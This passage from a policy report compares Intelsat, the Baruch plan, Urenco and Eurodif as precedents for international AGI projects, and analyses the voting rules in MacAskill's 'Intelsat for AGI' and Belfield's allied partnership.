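| United States (COMSAT) | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Western Europe | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |

The committee was supposed to seek unanimity and usually achieved it. When it didn't, a majority of votes cast could decide ordinary matters, so COMSAT could win such a vote alone, provided that other members with at least 8.5 votes between them were present to make a quorum.

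Fourteen kinds of decision needed more support, among them the choice of satellite, the budget, large contracts, users' charges and COMSAT's own pay as manager. The members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member. In 1964 the United States held 61 votes, so these decisions needed 73.5. Its allies had only 39 between them and could not pass any of these decisions without the United States, which in turn needed 12.5 of their votes.

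To block an American proposal, the allies had to withhold more than 26.5 votes. Britain, France and West Germany together had only 20.6, but Canada and Australia brought the total to 27.1. Western Europe could also block a proposal by acting as a group, because the Americans could get only 8.5 votes from Canada, Australia and Japan.

The requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 extra votes if the committee had not decided within 60 days. This applied only to choosing the satellites for the first global system and to budgets, contracts and launches for the early programme. No ally could supply 8.5 votes alone, since even Britain had only 8.4, but the three non-European allies together had exactly 8.5. A united Western Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not stop them. The negotiators probably chose the numbers for this purpose, given the exact match and the United States' insistence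 on including those three countries in the talks as a counterweight to Europe.

Admitting new members weakened the Europeans further. If newcomers had taken their full 17%, the Americans could have got the 12.5 extra votes they needed from newcomers alone, and Western Europe would have lost its power to block decisions by itself. The American share would have fallen by ten points, but the United States would have had more choice of partners. Fixed voting thresholds can therefore shift power considerably as membership grows, even when every founder's share shrinks at the same rate.

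### COMSAT's conflict of interest

COMSAT managed Intelsat and also had the most votes on the committee responsible for supervising its work. As manager, it recommended which satellites to buy, evaluated the bids and signed the contracts. One of its vice-presidents, John Johnson, also chaired the committee.

The agreements included some safeguards. COMSAT had to consult the committee before seeking bids for contracts it expected to exceed $500,000, and needed its approval before awarding them. It had to give any committee member the information that member needed to do the job. The committee could also select technicians from other countries to help assess designs, but COMSAT had to agree to each choice. The 12.5-vote rule prevented COMSAT from setting its own pay.

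An early dispute shows how the conflict could matter. NASA wanted satellite links to ships for its crewed space flights and offered to pay for a slightly upgraded satellite if Intelsat could supply it quickly. As Pelton recounts, the Swiss representative, Reinhold Steiner, objected that this would delay a satellite that had about five times the capacity and would let many more European countries connect. Johnson, who chaired the committee, persuaded it to build NASA's satellite first. Pelton, who worked for Johnson, recalls that at least three other members had to agree, although the 1964 text sets the requirement in votes rather than members. The choice may well have been commercially sound, since NASA was paying. But members had no independent manager to tell them whether it was, and COMSAT had reasons to please its own government.

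COMSAT also acted for the members when it allotted satellite capacity to users. The *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) explain that the rights and obligations under the allotment contracts belonged to the individual members in proportion to their quotas. They also call for any continuing agent's authority to rest on a formal instrument, such as an agency agreement. Members of an AI institution would have even more reason to want such an instrument if the developer managing the project also held shares in it.

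### The permanent agreement of 1971

The interim agreement of 1964 required members to negotiate permanent terms, which were meant to take effect by 1970. The United States accepted this requirement in exchange for a quick start on favourable terms. The interim agreement stayed in force until a replacement was ready, so delay suited the Americans. The talks lasted from 1969 to 1971, and the permanent terms took effect in February 1973.

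The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) gave every member state one vote in an Assembly of Parties, which considered general policy and amendments. A Board of Governors of about 20 members controlled budgets, contracts and charges, and its votes still depended on use of the system. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the agreement divided any excess equally among the other governors.

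Suppose the board had 21 governors and COMSAT accounted for half of all use. COMSAT would have to provide half of the capital but could cast only 40% of the votes. The other 20 governors would each gain half a percentage point, so one with 1% would rise to 1.5% and one with 10% would rise to 10.5%. The cap thus helped small members most, relative to their investment.

An important decision could pass in two ways. At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes could approve it, or all but three of the governors could approve it, however many votes they held. The United States had lost its automatic majority and its absolute veto. With 40% of the votes, it could still keep any proposal from reaching two-thirds, but it needed three other governors to stop a proposal from passing the second way.

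COMSAT's management of Intelsat ended gradually. The agreement gave COMSAT a contract to provide technical and operational services for six years, until February 1979. Until a director general took over, Intelsat's secretary general could observe COMSAT's major contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise the company. The permanent management then had to contract out as much technical work as practicable, so private companies kept an important role after COMSAT, the largest owner, stopped running the system.

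The new agreement was also looser about rival satellite systems. Members that wanted their own system for international public traffic had to consult the Assembly, which would consider whether the system was technically compatible and whether it would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm", but could only make recommendations. Domestic systems faced only a technical review, and systems built solely for national security were exempt. Levy's *INTELSAT* (1975) attributes the regime's form to an interplay of technology and politics. The regime had started as a single global agency, but that changed as governments learned what satellites could do.

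### Competition and privatisation

By Pelton's figures, Intelsat's annual charge for a telephone circuit fell from $64,000 in 1965 to $10,000 in the early 1980s, even though general prices more than doubled. Intelsat also connected South America and Africa directly. Calls between them had previously gone through North America and Europe.

Callers did not get the full benefit of the savings. Most of Intelsat's owners were national telephone monopolies that bought its capacity and resold it to the public. Pelton considers this the main flaw in Intelsat's design, because the owners had little reason to pass the savings on. Some used the money to subsidise other services, and developing countries valued the foreign currency that high charges brought in. His criticism is persuasive, partly because he helped set Intelsat's charges and generally admires the organisation. It implies that an AI institution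 could supply its members cheaply while their citizens still paid high prices.

High prices attracted competitors. From March 1983, several American companies asked to launch their own international systems. Cowhey and Aronson, in *The Great Satellite Shootout*, observed that Orion, the company leading the challenge, had no satellites or known customers. The Reagan administration nevertheless decided to allow competition for private business traffic while protecting Intelsat's public telephone service. This distinction was hard to enforce because a company's internal switchboard could pass public calls onto its private satellite link. Regional satellite systems and, from 1988, transatlantic fibre-optic cables took more of the market.

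Competition also undermined the way Intelsat served poor countries. Its rules required it to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service. When competitors forced down prices in rich countries, Intelsat also had to lower its prices in poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that this is why developed countries stopped supporting the arrangement. The end of the Cold War had also given the United States less reason to pay for goodwill in developing countries.

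Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Its later private equity owners burdened it with debt, and it eventually went bankrupt. In July 2025 the Luxembourg satellite operator SES completed its $3.1 billion purchase of the company, according to Converge Digest.

The member states kept a small intergovernmental organisation, now called ITSO, to protect the remaining public interests. These included rights to radio frequencies at particular orbital positions, which the members call their "Common Heritage" but the private company uses. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) states that the members have lost several of these positions in recent years. In the latest case, the national authority that registers the frequencies asked to cancel them four days before an amendment to strengthen the members' protection took effect. A public claim on an asset is evidently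 weak when others operate the asset and control its registration.

### How far Intelsat supports an AI version

MacAskill and Hadshar call Intelsat a "proof of concept" for a multilateral project to build a commercially and strategically important technology. They propose Intelsat as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable people at virtually all economically valuable mental work. They don't argue that such a project would be desirable, and they leave its membership, voting shares and enforcement for later work.

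Intelsat shows that a dominant country can share ownership of an important technology with its allies, employ private builders and still get a working system. The system was built fairly quickly, although it reached global coverage in 1969 rather than by the founding treaty's target of late 1967. But one success can't show how often such projects succeed, and another, the Enterprise, has never started operating. The case for an AI version therefore depends on how similar its conditions would be to Intelsat's, and MacAskill and Hadshar concede several differences.

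AI has more important military uses than Intelsat's satellites did. Armed forces kept their classified communications on separate satellites, so Intelsat's members could share the civilian system without sharing the most sensitive part of the technology. A general-purpose AI model can't be divided so easily, because the ability to find and repair flaws in software also helps an attacker. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting full technical access to a few close allies, perhaps the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence. That would make secrets easier to keep, but much of Intelsat's appeal was that almost any country could join and invest, and this would be lost.

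Governments also had far more control over satellites than they have over AI. They had paid for much of the early research, and the American government controlled the rockets. In 1965 it banned launching communications satellites from the United States unless they were part of Intelsat, and Europe had no launcher for such satellites until 1979. Control over launches probably protected Intelsat from competition better than any clause in its treaty. AT&T had planned a rival system and built an experimental satellite, but it did not yet have a satellite business to defend, whereas an AI version of COMSAT would face companies that already have large AI businesses.

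America's allies have more bargaining power over AI than they had over satellites. In the 1960s European governments considered threatening to build their own satellite system but realised they didn't have the technology. Today the United States depends on Taiwan for the manufacture of advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them. MacAskill and Hadshar think this dependence could make an agreement more attractive to both sides, though slower to negotiate. It would probably also make the 1964 terms unacceptable, because countries that can already interrupt the supply of chips have much less reason to accept an American majority. Europe accepted one for the interim period because it had no realistic alternative and expected to bargain from a stronger position later.

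## Nuclear precedents: a proposed world authority and two enrichment companies

Intelsat's members could share civilian satellites while their armed forces kept separate ones. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are harder to separate, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make the explosive for a bomb. In 1946 the United States proposed putting such plants under a world authority, but this failed. Groups of states later shared ownership of enrichment plants on a much smaller scale through two companies, Urenco and Eurodif, which gave their partners very different rights.

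### A world owner for the dangerous plants

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked five consultants how countries could use atomic energy without racing each other to build bombs. The consultants were three company executives, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and their chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran a public power and development agency. They started from the common assumption that states would promise not to make bombs and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, explains why they abandoned this assumption.

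Making reactor fuel and making bomb material are largely the same activity, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what the owner intended to do with the product. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to keep track of people as well as materials, and the consultants thought Americans would resent the prying as much as anyone. Good scientists were also unlikely to take a job looking for other people's dishonesty. Without them, the inspectorate would fall behind the technology and might not recognise a new kind of plant. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, and so have a reason to cheat too.

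The consultants' alternative was an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own and run everything dangerous. This would make violations much easier to prove. Where countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector has to show that a particular mine serves a military one, but if only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would still inspect, but its own engineers and geologists would do much of the work, and they would know the technology from using it.

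An activity counted as dangerous if it helped solve one of the main problems of making a bomb. Those problems were obtaining raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the rare form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction), and turning either into a weapon. The Authority would therefore control the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and build the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. Only the Authority could do research on nuclear explosives.

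Under licence from the Authority, others could use radioactive materials in medicine and science, run small research reactors and eventually generate electricity. The Authority would probably arrange these licences with states rather than directly with companies. It would own the fuel and lease it to licensees, and the lease would give its staff the right to enter the plant. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a licensed power reactor would require about one more from the Authority's own reactors, which would make the fuel. A public monopoly would therefore have produced about half of all nuclear power.

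Licensed power reactors would be safe only if their fuel could not be used in bombs. The consultants relied on "denaturing", which meant adding a substance that made the fuel unusable as an explosive but still usable in a reactor. They admitted that a country could reverse this with a large technical effort, and that new discoveries might make denatured material usable in weapons. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a history written for Congress, observed that after 25 years nobody had demonstrated denaturing in practice. Prospectors had also found uranium in places where the experts of 1946 had not expected it.

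The boundary between what the Authority would own and what it would license depended partly on technical forecasts, some of which were poor. The consultants expected the boundary to move, which was one reason they wanted the Authority to keep doing research. They did not settle who could move it. Some changes might need approval from individual states, others only from a United Nations body such as the Security Council, and the Authority might decide the rest.

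An international owner also has to put its plants in some country, whose army could seize them. The consultants didn't think guards could prevent this. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries so that, if one government seized those on its territory, its rivals would have similar ones on theirs. But this brings each host closer to having a bomb. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, thought a country that seized a plant could have a bomb within 12 months, compared with several years if it started from nothing.

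### Why the plan failed

Baruch changed the plan before presenting it. Mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership, and one of his advisers argued that countries where uranium was a by-product of other important mining would never accept it. His speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), offered "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and "dominion" over raw materials. Wu explains that "dominion", a vaguer term, left room for nationally owned mines under the Authority's control.

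Baruch also added punishments for states that broke the atomic agreement. The United Nations Charter let any of the five great powers veto action against itself, and he wanted to deny violators that veto. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), his automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic".

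The order of the steps caused as much trouble. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Other countries would have to admit the Authority's geologists much earlier, because a survey of raw materials had to come first. Vannevar Bush, a member of Acheson's committee, defended this order on the grounds that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. But the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory in exchange for American disarmament at some later date.

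Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because the Authority would interfere in countries' internal affairs. To address such fears, the United Nations commission proposed that the agency hold its plants in trust for all member states, and that the treaty, rather than the agency, set the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles among countries. The Soviet Union still objected. It tested its own bomb in 1949, and the talks ended that November.

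Baruch's changes probably did not decide the outcome. The Soviet Union opposed international ownership and intrusive inspection, both of which were already in the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, and reports that the American administration had itself given up hope by mid-1946.

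Researchers on AI governance mostly treat the plan as a warning, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), although some have revived the idea of international control. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the nuclear supply chain seems easier than AI's to control without disrupting industry. An AI authority would find it particularly hard to reproduce the simple test of a forbidden mine, because a data centre that can train a frontier model can also do a great deal of ordinary work, while uranium had few non-nuclear uses in 1946.

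### Urenco: a government committee above the company

In March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop the gas centrifuge together. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving slightly more uranium-235 near the centre. Passing the gas through many machines can raise the proportion of uranium-235 from less than 1% to the few per cent that most power stations need. Further passes through the same machines can raise it to roughly 90%, which is suitable for a bomb.

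The treaty text, in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), commits the three governments to promoting joint companies that enrich uranium commercially but may not make weapons-grade material. Each government, or the companies it nominates, may take an equal share, so public and private owners can hold stakes in the same company. In Urenco, the resulting company, the British and Dutch states have long held a third each and German electricity companies the remaining third.

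A Joint Committee of the three governments has authority over the company's board. Each government has one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. The committee decides whether centrifuge information, licences, equipment or enriched material may leave the three countries. It approves the joint companies' founding documents, their ownership and the sites of major plants. While the companies were building their first 350 tonnes of capacity (measured by the amount of enrichment work a plant can do), it also approved contract clauses with major financial implications. The companies must carry out its directives. Its listed powers do not cover prices or staffing, so the board can run much of the business without the governments' approval.

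The German government therefore has the same veto as the British and Dutch governments, although electricity companies hold the German shares. A treaty could similarly give governments a veto over exports of an AI system without requiring them to buy out its developer. But the three governments agreed on these rules before the joint companies existed, and they could contribute the progress their own countries had made on the centrifuge. An established AI developer would want a good reason to accept such a committee.

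The treaty also limits competition between the partners. No government may help to exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership. A government that wants a new research programme for commercial use must first offer it to the joint company, and may pursue it elsewhere only if the company doesn't accept within four months. Even then, the government must offer the company the results on fair terms before using them.

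The joint companies must use their best endeavours to meet orders from customers in the three countries, even if this requires a new plant. If the companies and the other governments won't provide all the extra money, the customer's own government can cover the shortfall, and the companies must then fill the order. This lets a government secure delivery without having to win a vote.

Later treaties allowed centrifuge plants in countries outside the original three. The Treaty of Washington, reproduced in umweltFAIRaendern's *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012), created a framework for a joint venture in the United States using the three countries' process. The Treaty of Cardiff, published by the UK Government, made a similar arrangement for France, where the state-owned nuclear company Areva intended to use Urenco's technology. By then, Urenco and Areva had a separate joint venture for centrifuge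 research and development.

People in the industry usually call this arrangement a "black box". A specialist manufacturer supplies complete centrifuges, and the plant's operator runs them without receiving the designs or the means to make more. The host gets a working plant and a more secure supply of fuel. The arrangement makes it easier to put plants in several countries, as the consultants of 1946 had wanted, without spreading the knowledge of how to build centrifuges.

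### A leak through a subcontractor

But Urenco's centrifuge designs had already leaked. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. According to the standard account, he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo and was assigned to help translate German centrifuge documents into Dutch, so he saw much more than his job required. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with design information and the names of the European companies that supplied the parts.

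Khan went on to lead Pakistan's enrichment programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Bannink discusses the network in a history of Urenco for Nuclear Monitor, a publication critical of nuclear power.

The Joint Committee's veto over transfers did not prevent the leak, because nobody asked the committee for permission. The veto could stop a government or a company from selling a design openly, but secrecy also depended on what each subcontractor let its employees see. The list of suppliers was also valuable, because Pakistan could try to buy components it could not yet make. One leak is too little evidence to estimate how often security fails in contractor chains, but this one helped several countries. An AI institution would have to apply its security rules to cloud providers and other subcontractors. It would also have less time to react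 to a theft, because stolen model weights are ready to use, whereas Khan needed years to build working centrifuges.

### Eurodif: a tenth of the shares and no uranium

Eurodif, founded in 1973, was a simpler arrangement. France hosted and ran one large enrichment plant, and its partners helped pay for it and bought the enriched uranium. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* notes that this had an advantage for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, because the partners took no part in operations and so had little chance to divert technology or material. French law governed the company, with no international agreement like the Treaty of Almelo above it.

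Iran joined Eurodif under the Shah. France and Iran signed a broad cooperation agreement in 1974. According to vLex's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*, a summary of a French court case, Iran agreed in February 1975 to lend $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, and the French state guaranteed repayment. Iran's atomic energy organisation took part through Sofidif, a company set up for the purpose.

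According to a report quoted in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, France held 28% of Eurodif directly, Italy held 25%, Belgium and Spain held 11% each, and Sofidif, which was 60% French and 40% Iranian, held the remaining 25%. Iran's indirect stake in Eurodif was therefore 10%, and France's total stake was 43%. But if Sofidif voted all its shares as its majority owner wished, France controlled 53% of Eurodif's votes and Iran controlled none. An indirect stake can give its owner money but no influence, and can help another shareholder reach a majority.

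Arms Control Today reports that the loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of Eurodif's enriched uranium, and that in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment services. The plant began operating in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. The new government, which at first had no interest in nuclear power, cancelled its agreement with Eurodif and stopped paying. It then demanded its loan back with interest, and French companies claimed compensation for the orders it had cancelled.

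The companies tried to claim the money that France owed Iran. After an arbitration award in July 1985, the French reactor builder Framatome asked French courts to freeze the funds set aside for repaying the loan, as vLex's *Ministry for Economic and Financial Affairs (Iran) v Société Framatome* records. Eurodif, which Iran partly owned, brought similar proceedings. Judges had to consider whether Iran's immunity as a foreign state protected the money. France had guaranteed repayment, but Iran still faced a long dispute over who should receive it.

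In a partial settlement that followed, France was to repay $330 million and the two governments would send the loan dispute to arbitration. Iran's parliament approved this in May 1987, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987). By 1991 Iran wanted nuclear fuel again. That July its foreign minister went to Paris to complete a final agreement but left without one. French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* said he had asked for enriched uranium at the last moment.

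At the end of 1991 the two sides settled. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and the French companies received compensation, partly from an export insurer. France still refused to deliver uranium, arguing that the supply contract had expired in 1990. Iran was also under Western sanctions by then. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later confirmed that Iran still owned 40% of Sofidif, but said that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium.

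Iran cites Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that it needs its own enrichment plants. This account leaves out that Iran had itself cancelled its deliveries and stopped paying for them. But France's position also shows that owning part of the plant did not entitle Iran to uranium. Its right to buy uranium came from a contract that could expire.

According to Arms Control Today, partners who could not see the technology also had trouble judging decisions about the plant, such as whether to invest in a new process, a problem that would have existed even without a revolution. A state that owned a tenth of an AI developer would have the same difficulty if the company asked its shareholders for $50 billion to train the next model. The state would need a right to technical information as well as its shares. To use the model, it would also need a separate supply contract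 that specified what would happen if the host country imposed sanctions.

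## Ownership and votes in the proposed international AI projects

Iran's stake in Eurodif gave it neither influence nor uranium, so a design for a shared AI project has to specify what each shareholder can decide as well as how much it owns. The most detailed proposal so far on both points is "Intelsat for AGI", a plan by the philosopher William MacAskill. Other proposals describe who would take part and what the project would do, but mostly leave ownership and votes undecided.

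MacAskill set out his plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it work in progress, doesn't currently plan to take the research further, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He gave numbers so that readers could see how such a project might work and criticise it. With those numbers, the voting rules have a serious problem.

### Who would own Intelsat for AGI

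MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Under his proposal, a coalition of democracies would oversee the development of AGI and later of superintelligence. He wants the coalition to have at least a short monopoly, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence.

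The plan has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan is also essential to that industry, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan and China could both buy shares as non-founding members. The founders have less than a tenth of the world's population, and MacAskill concedes that the choice is unrepresentative and unjust. He thinks it may still be the only feasible way to give more than one country a say.

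Members would stop training frontier models outside the project without its permission. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AI, and it would own the resulting models and other intellectual property. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, partly to attract them. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. To guard against an American takeover, the founders would share access to kill switches in the data centres and hold separate parts of the encrypted model weights.

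MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The last column of the table shows how the shareholders would divide that cost if buyers paid the same price per share as the founders and countries in good standing paid nothing for their 10%. Those countries would receive their shares as a reward for not training frontier models themselves.

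| Shareholder | Share | Votes | Contribution to $1 trillion |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| United States | 52% | Yes | $578 billion |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes | $167 billion |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear | $0 |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only | $256 billion |

On these assumptions, the United States would save more than $400 billion compared with paying for everything itself, and would keep a majority. MacAskill doesn't say how the other founders would divide their 15%. Each would pay about $21 billion if they divided it equally, but if they did so by economic size, New Zealand would get roughly 0.2%, too little for a seat on the board of governors, which requires more than 1% of the investment.

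Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, gives the reasons for weighting votes. It considers a first AGI project that becomes so powerful that it is in effect a world government. With one vote per country, each of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could gain power by increasing its population very quickly, especially if digital minds counted as citizens. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore prefer fixed, weighted votes, although they admit that the weights could become badly disproportionate over time.

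Partly for that reason, the arrangement would be temporary, like Intelsat's. The draft treaty calls for permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. It does not specify whether the interim terms would stay in force until the members agreed on permanent ones, as Intelsat's did.

### What the voting rules would allow

The calculations in this part don't appear in MacAskill's note, but they follow from its numbers.

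Most decisions would need a simple majority, and votes would be proportional to shares. With at least 52% of the votes, the United States would win every ordinary vote even if all the other members opposed it. It could also block any proposal, because the others would have at most 48%.

Major decisions would be harder to pass, such as choosing the company that develops the AI, limiting what goals and loyalties the AI may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. MacAskill's main text requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The voting summary in his draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds of the votes. This looks like an oversight, but dropping the founders' agreement would remove most of the allies' protection.

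The problem comes from letting companies buy shares without votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 voting points, or 67.5%. This is slightly more than two-thirds, so the United States could make every major decision alone under the draft treaty.

The United States wouldn't have to wait for companies to invest. The project would sell the 23% in stages, and presumably nobody would vote with unsold shares, so the United States would start with 67.5% of the votes. It would need an ally only after other countries had bought more than one percentage point of that 23%.

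These figures apply only if the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The plan is unclear about this because it bases votes on shares but lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership. Without votes for the 10%, the United States would start with 52 of 67 points, or 77.6%. Other countries would then have to buy more than 11 points before the United States needed anyone's support.

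The next table shows how many of the other founders the United States would have to persuade to pass a major decision. It assumes that these founders hold equal shares of about 1.9% each and that every non-founding country with a vote opposes the decision.

| Who holds the 23% | Does the 10% carry votes? | American share of votes | Allies needed under the draft treaty | Allies needed under the main text |
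|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 67.5% | 0 | 5 |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 77.6% | 0 | 5 |
| Other countries | Yes | 52.0% | 8 | 8 |
| Other countries | No | 57.8% | 5 | 5 |

If other countries bought all the shares for sale, the draft treaty and the main text would look equally strict, but only because the table counts those countries as opposing the United States. If one of them bought 15 points and voted with the United States, the two would have 67 of 100 points. Under the draft treaty they could then overrule all eight other founders, while under the main text they would still have to persuade five of those founders. Intelsat's European members faced a similar danger from newcomers.

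Requiring six founders to agree on major decisions also gives the chip-producing countries more influence than their money would. The five English-speaking founders would need the agreement of at least one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Together, those four countries could block any major decision while owning about 7.5% of the project.

Under the draft treaty, if the United States held two-thirds of the votes, it could choose the contractor, deploy a model and declare that another country was no longer in good standing. It could also amend the treaty, which requires the same majority, and so remove any safeguard that depended only on the treaty's wording.

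Restoring the founders' vote to the treaty would fix this. A margin like Intelsat's 12.5-vote rule would also help, because the United States would need another member's support no matter how large its share became.

Neither change would deal with decisions missing from the list. The draft doesn't classify budgets, senior appointments or the start of a training run as major decisions, so the United States could apparently decide these alone. It could probably also decide when to sell the remaining shares and how many to offer to companies, and selling to companies would protect its share of the votes. "Deployment" might not cover the project's own use of a model. If it doesn't, an American majority could decide whether to use an unreleased system to speed up AI research, which is one of the most important decisions the project would face.

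MacAskill deliberately accepts some of this. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a fairly small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. This could work, but only if those decisions include every one that could make the rest irrelevant.

### Belfield's partnership without allied votes

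*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership in which allies would probably have no formal votes. The US government, allied democracies and leading Western companies would jointly pay for large computing clusters and train frontier models on them. Belfield considers consensus, equal votes and votes weighted by contribution, but expects the US government to reject all three because they could lead to deadlock or leave it outvoted. He thinks it would notify and consult its partners and then decide for itself.

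Belfield's closest model is the F-35 fighter aircraft programme. The United States led it, one American company was the main contractor, and companies from allied countries competed for parts of the work. Partners joined in three tiers, which determined how much they paid, how much technology they received and how early they got their aircraft. Belfield acknowledges that the programme became notorious for delays and high costs.

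Belfield divides the partnership's growth into five phases. Governments would start by agreeing on the structure, money, companies and location of a pilot project. Other customers would already have ordered the newest chips, so the governments would promise to buy the next generation. In the second phase, the partnership would build a cluster with those chips and train a frontier model, with testing throughout. Participating countries might use the model over the internet, or the partnership might send copies of the weights to licensed companies and agencies. Belfield compares this to a uranium enrichment plant that supplies closely monitored power stations.

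If the pilot worked, the partnership would repeat the process with newer chips and more money. Every one or two years, members would decide whether to continue, so they wouldn't have to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at the outset. This is an advantage over a treaty that fixes all the shares before anyone knows whether the project can train a competitive model.

The fourth phase would bring in the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to it. The partnership would train models on these chips, then sell them to licensed companies and buy the next generation. Governments wouldn't ban companies from training frontier models. A developer that stayed outside could still build smaller models or adapt the partnership's, but its chips would always be a generation behind.

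The fifth phase would involve agreements with rivals, above all China. Belfield thinks letting China join would create an unacceptable risk of theft. The partnership could still share some safety results and allow monitoring of its training runs, much as the United States and Russia have monitored each other's nuclear weapons.

Companies would have a larger role than they did in Intelsat. Chip designers, chipmakers, cloud providers and AI developers would be partners and could profit from the models. Belfield thinks nationalisation is unlikely, since buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would bring lawsuits and political opposition. He wants the companies to cooperate willingly. But in the later phases, a company whose chip supply depended on joining would have little freedom to refuse.

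Belfield argues to the US government that allies could share the cost, that they control resources the United States needs, and that a joint project might be safer and less alarming to rivals than a secret American one.

The cost argument has weakened since 2024. Belfield expected a leading cluster around 2030 to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which even a very large company would find risky. OpenAI alone now plans to spend that much on Stargate. A trillion-dollar project might still need governments, but the US government needs allied money less urgently than Belfield's argument implies.

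Resources are a stronger reason to include allies. The United States can raise money at home, but it can't quickly replace Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese factories. Belfield adds that a clear joint lead would leave more time for safety work. He also argues that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack if the project were joint, because the United States would find it hard to persuade several allies to secretly support an attack.

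That last benefit depends on allies knowing what the project is doing and being able to stop it. Belfield relies on their ability to complain and, if necessary, leave. The Netherlands could set the project back by leaving and withholding equipment, but New Zealand probably couldn't. Even the Dutch threat would weaken once the project had trained its model. Belfield wants the clusters to be in the United States, protected by American security agencies, so the Americans would still have the weights if the Dutch left.

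Allies could bargain better if they had their own project. Belfield suggests that Europe, Canada and the East Asian chip producers could combine their resources without the United States, although he thinks they would much prefer to join an American project. MacAskill suggests threatening to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European company that challenged Boeing.

More states will be able to join the consortium behind EFAI, the planned European laboratory, according to Libnanews. The laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper. Mistral and the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML also plan to develop European computing capacity for advanced models, Hürriyet Daily News reports. These projects are still far too small to threaten the American companies, but they could give Europe the expertise to judge an American offer.

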